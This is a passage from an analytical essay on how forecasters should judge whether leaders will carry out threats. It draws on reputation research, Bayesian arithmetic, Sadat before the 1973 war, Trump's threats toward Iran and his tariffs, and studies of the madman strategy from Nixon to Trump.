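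Kathleen Powers, one of the reviewers, points out that participants in one experiment chose which information to read. Nearly 87% looked at the leader's statements at the start, but only 60% looked at the leader's behaviour in the second stage and 45% in the third. The results on broken promises therefore come only from people who chose to look at that behaviour. Powers thinks real governments may filter information similarly, which would help explain why first impressions last.

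Brian Blankenship, another reviewer, asks whether bluffing hurts leaders more than backing down alone does. In Lupton's experiments it apparently did not. Participants rated leaders who backed down after talking tough as more resolute than leaders who backed down after sounding weak. Kennedy seems to have suffered for failing to act on his words, but nobody can know what Khrushchev would have thought if Kennedy had said less.

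It is also unclear how much of a country's reputation a new leader inherits. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's bad reputation was about as damaging after the leader who had yielded left office as before. In a 2018 analysis, summarised in Women Also Know Stuff's *Danielle Lupton, Ph.D*, Lupton found more consistent effects for leaders than for countries. Both studies are consistent with the idea that leaders and countries have separate reputations, so a forecaster judging a new president should probably start with the country's record and give it less weight fairly quickly.

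### How much a record should move a forecast

A forecaster can combine a starting estimate with a new record by treating the estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases:

forecast = (starting rate × its weight + threats carried out) ÷ (weight + new threats)

Suppose a forecaster expects a president to carry out 25% of his tariff threats, which is close to Bloomberg's count for Trump. If the forecaster gives that estimate the weight of four past threats, it is equivalent to one threat carried out in four. Five empty threats in a row would then lower it to one in nine, or 11%. If the forecaster gives it the weight of 20 past threats, the same five would lower it from five in 20 to five in 25, or 20%.

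| New record | Estimate worth 4 cases | Estimate worth 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% |
| Five empty threats | 11% | 20% |
| Five empty threats, then one carried out | 20% | 23% |
| Twenty empty threats | 4% | 13% |

How much weight to give an unfulfilled threat depends on how much follow-through varies between speakers and between kinds of threat. If every president carries out about a quarter of such threats, five unfulfilled threats in a row mean little, because that would happen 24% of the time by chance. If some presidents carry out nearly all their threats and others almost none, five in a row are good evidence that this president almost never follows through. However long the record, the next threat could still be real, so the "always" in "Trump Always Chickens Out" can't be right as a forecast.

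The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a case. If the president threatened the same tariff five times, that is closer to one miss than five, and a 25% estimate given the weight of four earlier cases falls only to 20%. If targets gave in to two of five separate threats, only the other three are evidence of bluffing, and the estimate of his sincerity falls to 14%. Old misses should count for less than recent ones, especially if the reasons for them no longer apply.

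New evidence can easily outweigh the whole record. An 11% chance that the government will act is odds of about 1 to 8. If the government then does something eight times as likely when it is about to act as when it isn't, the chance rises to 50%. A starting chance of 20% would rise to 67%. The new evidence therefore matters more than whether the forecaster starts at 11% or 20%.

### Sadat's year of decision

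Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970, three years after Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula. He declared that 1971 would be the "year of decision", but it passed without a war or a settlement. In 1972 he vowed to push Israel out of the occupied territories by the next birthday of the Prophet Muhammad, and that date passed too. In the spring of 1973 he told important visitors that he would attack in June or July.

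American officials mostly read this as a bargaining tactic. On 20 April the head of the CIA told National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger that fighting was not imminent and that Sadat was "talking tough as a tactic" (CIA's *Egyptian Military Intentions* (1973)). A month later, CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973), a formal intelligence estimate, described a "campaign of threats" that Sadat hoped would lead the United States to pressure Israel. It added that the campaign could get out of control.

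American diplomats in Egypt were less sure that Sadat had a plan. In the State Department's *Telegram From the U.S. Interests Section in Cairo*, they reported that he seemed to have no clear idea of what he would do. They wrote that he knew talking of war without acting was hurting his credibility, but that he was angry and frustrated and might believe his own threats as he made them.

Some evidence already suggested that Sadat might be serious. CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, found that recent Arab military moves meant little individually but together could be preparation for war, though they could also be psychological pressure. National Security Council (1973) staff listed training on new equipment in Egypt and Syria and reports of aircraft transfers between Arab countries. A cable, CIA's *Views on the Probability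 That Egyptian President Sadat Seriously Is Considering Launching Hostilities* (1973), reported that well-informed Egyptians who had long thought Sadat was bluffing now considered him serious. The State Department's intelligence bureau made the strongest prediction, a "better than even bet" of war by autumn, according to the National Security Archive (2013), which published its memo.

No attack came in June or July 1973. When Egyptian forces gathered near the Suez Canal in early October, Israeli intelligence took it for an exercise, since Egypt had held one almost every year (The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*). Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, surprising both Israel and the United States.

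Sadat's unfulfilled threats were only one reason for the surprise. A retrospective paper published by the CIA (2012) says that he had "cried wolf" and that it was reasonable to read his rhetoric as a negotiating tactic. But Cohen and Davis (2012) stress the belief that Egypt would not attack a much stronger opponent. Israel had also called up its reserves for earlier false alarms. Mordechai Gazit, a former senior Israeli official quoted by the Washington Institute, blames the decision not to do so again on complete trust in the standing army. The Americans also relied on Israeli judgement. Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, later said that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves" (National Security Archive).

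Judging Sadat by his power would therefore have misled a forecaster as badly as judging him by his record. Press also considers interests, and the May estimate did note that Sadat found the existing situation intolerable, but analysts gave this too little weight relative to Israel's military advantage.

Egypt's three missed deadlines were weaker evidence than they seemed. If the invented starting point of 25% counts as four cases, they would lower the forecast only to 14%. One of the three may not have been a bluff, since negotiations had seemingly averted an attack in May 1973, according to the CIA's retrospective. Egypt was also better equipped in 1973 than in 1971, so it had less reason to wait.

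Each deadline Sadat missed also made missing another more damaging to him at home. A run of empty threats is evidence that the speaker bluffs, but it may also make him more likely to carry out the next threat, because another bluff would hurt him more.

Alpher (2023), who worked in Israeli intelligence at the time, says in *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War* that Israeli leaders belittled Sadat's peace feelers before the war, as well as discounting his threats. A government that stops listening to a leader may miss an offer that would have made the threat unnecessary.

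### The forecast that Trump would not attack Iran

In May 2025, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *The bully's pulpit*, a study of when Trump uses military force. The study compared his threats with his actions in both terms and concluded that he behaves like a playground bully, who intimidates everyone but hits only those who can't hit back. It rejected the idea that he is a reckless madman.

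The threats Trump had carried out usually followed a recent provocation, had a limited objective and posed little risk of a wider war. His missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 fitted this description. The killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 fitted it less well, because many people feared that it would start a war, but the head of the CIA had assured Trump that Iran's response would be limited. Trump had not attacked North Korea after promising it "fire and fury", nor Iran after its attack on Saudi oil facilities in 2019. The study concluded that attacks on Iran, Denmark or Mexico were unlikely.

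The study has some weaknesses as a source of base rates. It reports that force did not follow the large majority of threats, but its text gives no overall rate. It credits ChatGPT for the data in its chart of Trump's threatening language. It also notes that he sometimes used force without threatening it, so a count of threats would miss some attacks.

By then, Trump had given Iran about 60 days to agree to a nuclear deal. The deadline ran out around 11 June, according to Doran's *The Ultimate Deception* (2025). Israel attacked on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, so the ECFR's forecast had failed within seven weeks.

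Iran answered the American strikes with a single missile attack on an American-run air base in Qatar. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a quick raid. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, an analysis published by the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, argues that these two events made the White House confident about attacking Iran again.

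On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating, the United States and Israel began a much larger war. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior figures. Trump said it would last a month. Iran struck American and allied positions across the Gulf and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied gas exports. Oil had cost $60 to $70 a barrel before the war and peaked near $140.

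Even during the war, Trump did not carry out some of his threats. He threatened to annihilate Iranian "civilization" if the strait stayed shut, but did not do so when it stayed shut. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and a framework for talks in June, but within days of the June agreement Iran was restricting shipping again and both sides were continuing military operations. His threats against Iran therefore include some of his emptiest and some that he carried out with the greatest consequences.

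### Was the pattern wrong?

An "unlikely" event can happen without the forecast having been bad. Suppose a forecaster in May 2025 was 80% confident in the ECFR's account, and thought that it implied a 5% chance of an American attack on Iran within a year. The other 20% went to a rival account in which Trump attacks whenever he expects little retaliation, which implied a 40% chance. The overall forecast would have been 12%. (All these numbers are invented.)

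After the June strikes, that forecaster should have had only 33% confidence in the ECFR's account and put the chance of another attack in the following year at 28%. Repeating the original forecast in February 2026 would have been a mistake, even though one attack did not prove it wrong.

The June strikes also fit the ECFR's own criteria fairly well. They had a limited objective, and Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week. The ECFR may have erred in counting Iran as strong. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how Iran's military position eroded during 2024. It also argues that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly, which the ECFR had treated as a reason for Trump to be careful, invited an attack. Most of the change in Iran's circumstances came before the ECFR made its forecast.

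The war of 2026 is much harder to reconcile with the pattern. The ECFR had written that long or risky military operations seemed to be "an anathema" to Trump, and this one was both. Defenders of the pattern could reply that he expected a short war, because Iran had barely responded in June and Venezuela had gone well. That is plausible, but it changes the rule from "he attacks weak countries" to "he attacks countries he thinks are weak". Forecasters can use the new rule only if they can tell in advance which countries he thinks are weak. Otherwise, they could explain any attack afterwards by saying he must have thought the country was weak.

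The ECFR probably identified Trump's preference for easy targets correctly but misjudged which targets he would consider easy. Its forecast about Denmark held up better, since Trump dropped his Greenland tariffs in January 2026 and had not used force in Greenland by August. "Trump Always Chickens Out" was an even worse guide to Iran, because it began as a joke about tariffs. A president can cancel a tariff quickly, so Trump's record on tariffs is poor evidence of whether he will carry out a threat to bomb.

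### How Tehran read the threats

Doran, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that Iran's leaders thought Trump's threats in the spring of 2025 were empty. He points out that Trump had promised to hold Iran responsible for every attack by its Houthi allies in Yemen, but then made a separate truce with them. On 4 June Khamenei said, "The U.S. can't do a damn thing about our program". Israel attacked nine days later and killed senior Iranian officers at home in bed.

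Khamenei's remark is on record, but Doran's account of what he privately believed is conjecture. A leader who expected an attack might have said the same thing to reassure Iranians or to avoid looking weak in the talks. The officers' deaths are also weak evidence about Trump, because Israel killed them. The officers may have believed Trump was serious and still expected him to hold Israel back until the next round of talks, due that Sunday. Doran himself describes good reasons to expect this, including a report that Trump had blocked an Israeli attack planned for May.

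By February 2026, at least some people in Tehran took the danger seriously. Eight days before the war, Vatanka (2026) reported in *Iran considers its response to potential renewed US-Israeli strikes* that Iranian officials and analysts expected a short, intense American campaign against Iran's missiles. One establishment analyst, Mostafa Khoshcheshm, thought Trump wanted only an easy show of force, though he too warned against taking war lightly. Few expected Iran to give in. Its leaders thought deterrence had ended the June war and that giving up their missiles would leave them exposed.

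If Vatanka is right, Iran largely believed the threat it defied in 2026. Forecasters should therefore be careful about assuming that a government that defies a threat doesn't believe it. The Texas National Security Review article adds that Iranian views are hard to judge from open sources, and that Iran's leaders did not all hold the same view.

Washington also had to judge whether Iran would carry out its threats. Iran had a history of making extreme threats and acting cautiously, as Vatanka notes, and its response in June 2025 had been small. In early 2026 Khamenei warned that "If you start a war, it will become a regional war", and the war that followed did become regional. The American government's confidence before the war looks a lot like Israel's in 1973, but without records of American deliberations, nobody can say how much the government dismissed Iran's warnings because of its earlier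 restraint.

### When people stop reacting

After Trump announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, markets lost trillions of dollars and more than 75 governments rushed to negotiate. By August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer was reporting that similar threats barely moved markets or governments. "We don't take them so seriously anymore", said Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who leads its delegation for relations with the United States. Officials had noticed that Trump retreated over Greenland when Europe was united, while Europe's early trade concessions had led only to more demands.

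Some of this indifference may have little to do with disbelief. Britain said that the latest tariffs would leave its exporters largely unaffected, and Mexico's economy minister said that one tariff was replacing another. Both governments may have believed Trump and not minded much. Brazil refused to drop the prosecution of its former president even though Trump imposed a 50% tariff over it, so disbelief doesn't explain its defiance.

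When traders stop believing a president's threats, share prices fall less after each announcement, which removes one of the reasons he might back down. Suppose a tariff would cut share prices by 5% (an invented figure). If traders think there is an 80% chance that it will take effect, prices fall about 4% when the president announces it and another 1% when it starts. If they think the chance is 10%, prices fall only 0.5% at first and another 4.5% when the tariff starts. The total damage is the same, but the president gets almost no warning of it. Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs a day after share prices fell sharply, and he might have gone ahead if the market had been calmer.

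Disbelief also makes threats less useful for bargaining. Ronald Neumann, a former American ambassador, told the Inquirer that Trump's mix of threats, bombing and retreat had made him look desperate to the Iranians, who as experienced bargainers would see no need to lower their demands. A president who no longer wins concessions by bluffing has less reason to bluff, so he might make fewer threats, and the remaining ones would be more likely to be sincere. But he might also keep making threats to please his supporters, in which case they would be as unreliable as before.

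A leader who has backed down from one threat might carry out another to make people believe the next one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research by Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic, who found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down in a crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. They also give the example of Gerald Ford. When Cambodia seized the American ship Mayaguez in 1975, he responded aggressively, partly to show resolve after the Vietnam War.

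The Canadian tariffs of August 2026 are consistent with the idea that leaders carry out more threats once people stop reacting. Markets hardly moved when the White House announced the tariffs in July, and Trump then imposed them. But the tariffs also had a statutory basis and a start date, which may be enough to explain why he followed through. Nobody seems to have measured whether this effect exists.

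One EU diplomat told the Inquirer that ignoring Trump's outbursts usually worked but was "tricky", because "He doesn't always chicken out." Jeremy Shapiro, who directs the ECFR's US programme, fears that Trump will respond to losing influence by looking for other ways to take risks with American power. Before the midterms, analysts also told the Inquirer that ignoring his threats could make events less predictable if Republicans lost either chamber of Congress and he turned to more unilateral executive action.

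## Unpredictability as a deliberate strategy

Some leaders have tried to appear irrational or unpredictable so that other governments would believe threats they would otherwise dismiss. This is called a madman strategy. Richard Nixon coined the name, but Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave the first full account in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness".

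Ellsberg imagined a "blackmailer" who makes a demand and threatens a war that would be terrible for both sides. According to *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019), Ellsberg thought the blackmailer could make this threat believable in two ways. He can seem so erratic that he is "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he can seem consistent but have strange preferences, such as not minding how many people die. Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked on nuclear strategy, similarly argued that being rational and cool-headed can be a handicap in a conflict. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the lecture as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to presidents.

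### Ambiguity, chance and real instability

A government that practises deliberate ambiguity refuses to say what it will do, but the strategy doesn't depend on anyone doubting its sanity. In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described Trump's tariff policy as "strategic uncertainty", in which a negotiator doesn't reveal where he will end up. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, treat "strategic uncertainty" as another name for the madman theory. Taken literally, though, Bessent's description fits ordinary bargaining.

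Randomised choice is a different kind of unpredictability. A tax authority can rationally pick returns to audit by lottery and publish the odds. Taxpayers then know exactly how likely an audit is, but not whether they will face one.

A leader who seems unstable may really be unstable rather than pretending. McManus points out that other governments can react only to what they believe, so a convincing act should affect them in the same way as real instability. The difference still matters to forecasters because a leader who is pretending can stop when the act does more harm than good.

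Schelling's best-known example of apparent craziness is an example of commitment. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window looks insane, but Lawyers, Guns & Money (2017), a politics blog, points out that he has made himself totally predictable. The American garrison in West Berlin worked similarly. It was too small to stop a Soviet attack, but an attack would have killed so many Americans that the United States would have had to respond. According to Sandeep Baliga, a game theorist interviewed by Kellogg Insight, Schelling thought consistent behaviour deterred opponents better than the unpredictability that Nixon favoured.

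### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for a madman strategy has three premises:

1. Carrying out the threat would hurt the leader more than it is worth, so a rational leader would not do it.
2. The target thinks the leader may not be rational.
3. The target would lose so much if the leader acted that even a small chance of it is worse than giving way.

If all three hold, the target gives way. In an invented example, the target would lose 10 units by meeting the leader's demand and 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should concede if it thinks refusing creates more than a 1% chance of war. In the earlier example, where Canada would lose 20 units from a tariff, the threshold was 50%. A little doubt about the leader's sanity may therefore be enough to make a nuclear threat work, but not a tariff threat.

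A nuclear threat can succeed even if the target is 98% sure it is empty, so a forecaster who sees a government give way should not conclude that the threat was likely to be carried out.

*War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) models the idea formally. In the model, peace is the only outcome when each leader knows that the other is rational. But if one leader suspects that the other might be a type who always behaves aggressively, a rational opponent may gain by imitating that type.

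### The assurance problem

The three premises don't cover what happens to a target that complies. Schelling noted that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot, since otherwise there is no reason to stop.

Let p be the chance that the leader inflicts the harm if the target defies him, and q the chance that he inflicts it anyway if the target complies. If the harm would cost the target L and the concession would cost it c, the target should comply only if

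(p − q) × L > c

With the same invented costs, the target concedes only if p exceeds q by more than 1 percentage point. A leader who seems 5% likely to attack if defied and 1% likely if obeyed gets the concession, but one who seems 30% likely if defied and 29.5% likely if obeyed does not, even though he is much more frightening. His target might do better to arm itself or attack first.

Anyone who makes a threat also has to make a believable promise not to carry it out if the target complies. This is harder for a supposed madman, because if he ignores consequences when he threatens, he may also ignore them when deciding whether to keep his promise.

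In his first term, Trump demanded a new North American trade agreement, and Canada negotiated one with him. Seitz and Talmadge observe that he reopened the matter in his second term and has justified his trade measures against Canada at various times by citing defence spending, fentanyl and unfair trade. Canadian officials could make a concession on any of these and still not know whether it would end the pressure.

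### Nixon's secret nuclear alert

Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman wrote in his memoirs that Nixon explained the madman theory to him in 1968. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think that "I might do anything to stop the war". They would hear that he was obsessed with communism and had his hand on the nuclear button, and Nixon predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris begging for peace within two days.

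By March 1969, Nixon's staff were listing possible "signals" that the United States was ready to escalate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. Nixon began secretly bombing communist bases in Cambodia that month, but the Paris peace talks remained deadlocked. In October he ordered a secret worldwide alert. The National Security Archive reports that nuclear bombers were on higher alert for nearly three weeks, and that missile submarines in the Pacific and other forces also raised their readiness. At the end of October, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew an exercise over eastern Alaska.

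Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence, but not the American public or allied governments, to notice the alert. According to the National Security Archive, the commanders who carried it out could only guess at its purpose. Sagan and Suri found in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that commanders resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others more vigorously to suit their own organisations. As a result, Nixon had not chosen the details of the signal the Soviets were watching.

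The Soviets seem to have made little of Nixon's alert, and their policy on Vietnam did not change. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) reports that Soviet policymakers said in later interviews that they had noticed changes in American forces but had no idea of the reason. Seitz and Talmadge's 2025 article mentions some evidence that Moscow thought the alert was about its border conflict with China. The National Security Archive suggests that the Soviets may have thought the alert was a bluff, and one Soviet official later said that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions.

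Historians are not sure the alert was part of a madman strategy. State Department historians with full access to the classified files found "no definitive explanation" for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). In a 1972 memo published by the National Security Archive, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger said the strategy was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'". The memo is good evidence that the strategy existed, but weaker evidence that it explains an alert three years earlier. If historians can't establish the alert's purpose from the American files, Soviet analysts had little chance of inferring it from submarine movements.

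The alert shows how hard it is to send such a message, but not whether the Soviets would have given way if they had understood it. Although the alert was a bluff, it could have caused a real nuclear disaster. Some units relaxed their peacetime safety rules, and a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons nearly had an accident.

### Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam and Qaddafi

McManus argues that the effect of a leader's apparent madness depends on what kind it is. A leader may seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally, or to act without weighing the consequences. Either kind may be limited to particular issues or situations, or may extend to everything the leader does. She illustrates each combination with a case. She expects apparent madness to help a leader in a crisis only when it is limited, because the target can then believe that a concession will bring peace.

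| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to some issues or situations | Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938: Britain gave way | Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59: Britain was ready to concede, the US was not |
| Applies to everything | Saddam Hussein: the US invaded Iraq in 2003 | Muammar Qaddafi: the US bombed Libya in 1986 |

In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad". He was certain that Hitler would go to war if denied the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, but hoped that Hitler wanted only to unite ethnic Germans and would then stop. Hitler encouraged this hope by promising that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe. He got the territory, but Britain stopped relying on his assurances after he occupied Prague in March 1939.

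In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had earlier said that Khrushchev was often drunk and might "commit irrational acts", but the British ambassador in Moscow thought Khrushchev "a normal human being, with a normal family life". Britain was worried enough to want a compromise, but President Eisenhower accepted the risk of war, and Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum. Nixon, then vice president, met Khrushchev in 1959, decided that his rages were for show, and ten years later tried something similar on the Soviets.

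British intelligence judged Saddam to be a rational man who always wanted more power, while the Reagan administration saw Qaddafi as generally irrational. In both cases the United States attacked instead of bargaining. It was much stronger than Iraq or Libya, so it had less to fear than Britain did in 1938. McManus accepts that other factors affected all four outcomes and presents the cases as a check that her theory is plausible, not as proof.

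### What happens to leaders with a reputation for madness

In a larger test, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) measured leaders' reputations for madness from news reports. An early version of the research counted how often reports described a leader with words such as "crazy", "irrational" or "erratic". The main data set contains 62,384 observations, each pairing one leader with another in a given year.

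McManus found that other countries started more military disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness than with leaders who did not, even after she allowed for military power, distance and recent conflicts. This is evidence against the idea that such a reputation deters other countries. The effect was larger for leaders with a strong reputation for madness than for those with a slight one, and it held up in nearly all of her alternative tests.

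Her results for crises are less reliable. In 759 disputes, targets responded with military threats or force more often when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. But such leaders started only about 14 of these disputes, and the effect disappears if McManus averages a leader's reputation over five or ten years. *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage* (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017), the early version of the study, found the reverse. Targets responded to "really mad" leaders 43% of the time, compared with 57% for sane ones. The "really mad" leaders still won far fewer of the disputes they started.

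McManus did find one condition in which apparent madness helped. A leader with a slight reputation for it met less resistance if his country had under about 40% of the two sides' combined military power. This result comes from a correction, McManus (2020), which replaced the article's original findings on military power because of a coding error. It rarely applies to an American president, whose country has a larger share than that against almost everyone he threatens.

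The corrected tables also show that leaders with a strong reputation for madness were less likely than others to respond with military threats or force when another country started a dispute with them. This may be because some of these leaders faced unusually determined enemies, but the result is still a reason not to forecast a violent reaction just because newspapers call a leader crazy.

### Bargaining gains and costs at home

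Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) is more favourable to the madman theory than most research. In five survey experiments, he found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. Experiments can vary how mad a leader seems while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with real leaders such as Saddam or Khrushchev. However, survey respondents don't face the risk of war that real adversaries face when they defy such a leader.

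Schwartz argues in Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* that voters want competent leaders and turn against one who seems crazy. Foreign governments may then doubt that he has enough support to carry out his threats. Fear of this backlash may be why Nixon hid his madman strategy from Americans, but the secrecy also made the 1969 alert harder for the Soviets to interpret. Trump's tariffs, by contrast, were public, and after voters, businesses and investors reacted badly in April 2025, he paused many of them for 90 days, though he had not yet made any deals.

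### Did unpredictability win concessions in 2025?

Seitz and Talmadge think that madman tactics usually fail because the target doesn't understand the message, doesn't believe it, or doesn't trust the leader to stop if it complies. Advisers and allies often make the threat less credible. While Trump was threatening North Korea in 2017, for example, his defence secretary said that the American goal "is not war". They also argue that the April tariff pause gave Trump a reputation as "reckless yet still cost-sensitive", whereas madman tactics require a leader to seem indifferent to costs.

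Most of their evidence is a list of failures, which alone can't show that madness was the problem, because threats by ordinary leaders often fail too. Fewer than half of the military threats in Sechser's data succeeded, and no president of any temperament has persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. McManus's large study is better evidence on this point because it compares supposed madmen with other leaders.

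The best evidence that unpredictability works in trade comes from 2025, when the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers in return for relief from Trump's tariffs, and Britain made some limited concessions in a trade deal. McManus also cites some support from laboratory experiments, in which emotionally inconsistent negotiators won larger concessions.

Seitz and Talmadge attribute the British concessions to American economic strength. I think they are mostly right, but the theory suggests a sharper test.

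A madman strategy should help most when carrying out the threat would also badly hurt the country making it, because nobody would believe such a threat from a leader they thought rational. A tariff on Vietnam or Israel does the United States fairly little harm, so a rational president could impose one. The 145% tariff on China was harmful enough to the United States that only an irrational president would have kept it in place, and Trump cut it to 30% without getting any specific, substantial concession.

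Unpredictability may still have helped a little, perhaps by making governments hurry to negotiate. Any advantage probably shrinks with repeated use. Fortune (2026) argues that Nixon's pose could work only because it was exceptional in an orderly system, and that constant unpredictability becomes noise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) observes that Trump does openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret.

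### What contradictory statements are worth

A leader with a madman strategy wants other governments to think he might do anything and to be unable to predict what he will do. If he would threaten, relent and threaten again regardless of his plans, each statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not help a forecaster tell which plan he will follow. The contradictions should still lead the forecaster to consider a wider range of outcomes.

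In a hypothetical example, a company sees an 80% chance of a 25% tariff, a 10% chance of no tariff and a 10% chance of a 50% tariff. If it learns that the president is being unpredictable on purpose, it might raise the chances of no tariff and of a 50% tariff to 30% each. The average expected tariff is still 25%, and an angry post from the president is no reason to raise it, but the company now has more reason to prepare for both extremes.

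The range should include only what the leader might be willing to do. Under the argument's first premise, a rational leader using a madman strategy doesn't want to carry out his most extreme threats, so evidence that the madness is an act should make those threats seem less likely to come true. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a leader is acting, a 2% chance that he would carry out a catastrophic threat if he is, and a 40% chance if he isn't. The overall chance is about 10%. If new evidence makes the forecaster 95% sure that it is an act, the chance falls to about 4%.

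### Telling a strategy from the appearance of one

The most useful evidence that a leader is being unpredictable on purpose is what the leader says privately before the outcome is known. In 2017 Trump reportedly told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, not to give South Korea 30 days to make concessions on a trade agreement, and to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". This is strong evidence that Trump was deliberately putting on an act in that negotiation, though not that he did so in every later one.

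Even then, it may have been only partly an act, since a volatile leader can notice that his volatility is useful and exaggerate it. Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, reportedly took a letter withdrawing from the agreement off Trump's desk to keep him from signing it. Cohn evidently thought Trump might really pull out.

Public explanations are much weaker evidence, because officials have a reason to call a confusing policy a strategy whether or not there was one. Bessent spoke of strategic uncertainty only after the tariffs had caused alarm. In April 2026 officials promoted the madman theory to journalists as an explanation of Trump's conduct towards Iran. *Who the Madman Theory Is Really For* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that they were selling the idea to Americans. Telling newspapers that the president was pretending to be mad risked undermining any attempt to convince Tehran that he was.

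The pattern of a leader's statements is better evidence of a deliberate strategy than their success, since a frightened government may make concessions even to a leader who has no plan. A leader using unpredictability deliberately should be most erratic when there is something to bargain for, and should calm down once the target complies. Trump's threats against foreign films, which came with no demand, don't fit this well. Brown University's database of his tariff statements could show whether his contradictions cluster around negotiations, but nobody seems to have used it for that yet.

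## Contradictory statements without a strategy behind them

A leader can contradict himself without trying to confuse anyone. He may be angry or undecided, he may have learned something, or he may be repeating the adviser he spoke to last. Sometimes he is consistent and his staff contradict him. A list of quotations may not show which of these happened, but they imply different things about what he will say next and what the government will do.

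| Cause | Next statement | Eventual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | Depends on what provokes him next | Unchanged, unless someone turns the remark into an order |
| Undecided preferences | Moves among the same few options | Hard to predict until a deadline forces a choice |
| New information | Sticks to the new position | Follows the new position |
| Rival advisers | Echoes whoever has his attention | Favours the adviser who drafts the order |
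| Staff corrections | Staff restate the old policy, and he may repeat himself | Old policy from day to day, perhaps his own view in a crisis |

In October 2025, for example, a Canadian television advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan in favour of free trade angered Trump. He broke off trade talks and announced an extra 10% tariff on Canada. Edward Alden, in the Council on Foreign Relations collection *A Year After 'Liberation Day,' Experts Review the Costs of Trump's Tariffs* (2026), calls such outbursts "impulsive". Trump had not imposed the tariff by the time the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, but the talks did stop, since he could stop them just by refusing to talk.

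In February 2016, Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, was undecided about whether Britain should leave the European Union. He wrote one newspaper column in favor of leaving and another in favor of staying, then published the one in favor of leaving. A forecaster who had read both drafts would have done best to put the odds of him backing Leave near 50% and wait for more evidence.

A change of position caused by new information should last. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear power stations. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011 it shut the oldest ones, and that summer it committed to closing the rest. Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risks. An important state election two weeks after the disaster may also have influenced her, but she did not switch back after the election.

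When advisers disagree, a government can seem to change its mind simply because a different adviser is speaking. In April 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly persuaded Trump to pause most of his new tariffs while Peter Navarro, the adviser who most favoured them, was in another meeting. Navarro then said the government could reach "ninety deals in ninety days", but it completed two. A forecaster should check who is speaking before treating two statements as a contradiction, and should note when one of the rivals leaves.

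These causes are easier to tell apart afterwards than at the time. Trump said he had paused the tariffs because more than 75 countries had asked to negotiate, which would count as new information, but falling markets are at least as good an explanation.

### Stable aims and unstable details

Trump has wanted tariffs for about forty years. In 1987 he bought full-page newspaper advertisements urging the United States to "tax" rich allies such as Japan, and two years later he called for a tariff of 15% to 20% on Japanese goods.

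The rates, dates and targets of Trump's tariffs have changed repeatedly. A week after announcing his April 2025 tariffs, he cut most of them temporarily to 10% and raised the rate on China to 125%.

After the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, he rebuilt them under other laws. Atlantic Council's *Trump Tariff Tracker*, from another Washington think tank, sets out what each law requires:

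| Law | What has to happen first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122 (1974) | A "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficit | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it |
| Section 301 (1974) | An investigation of unfair trade practices, lasting up to a year | Expires after four years unless renewed |
| Section 232 (1962) | A Commerce Department report on national security, due within 270 days | No expiry date |
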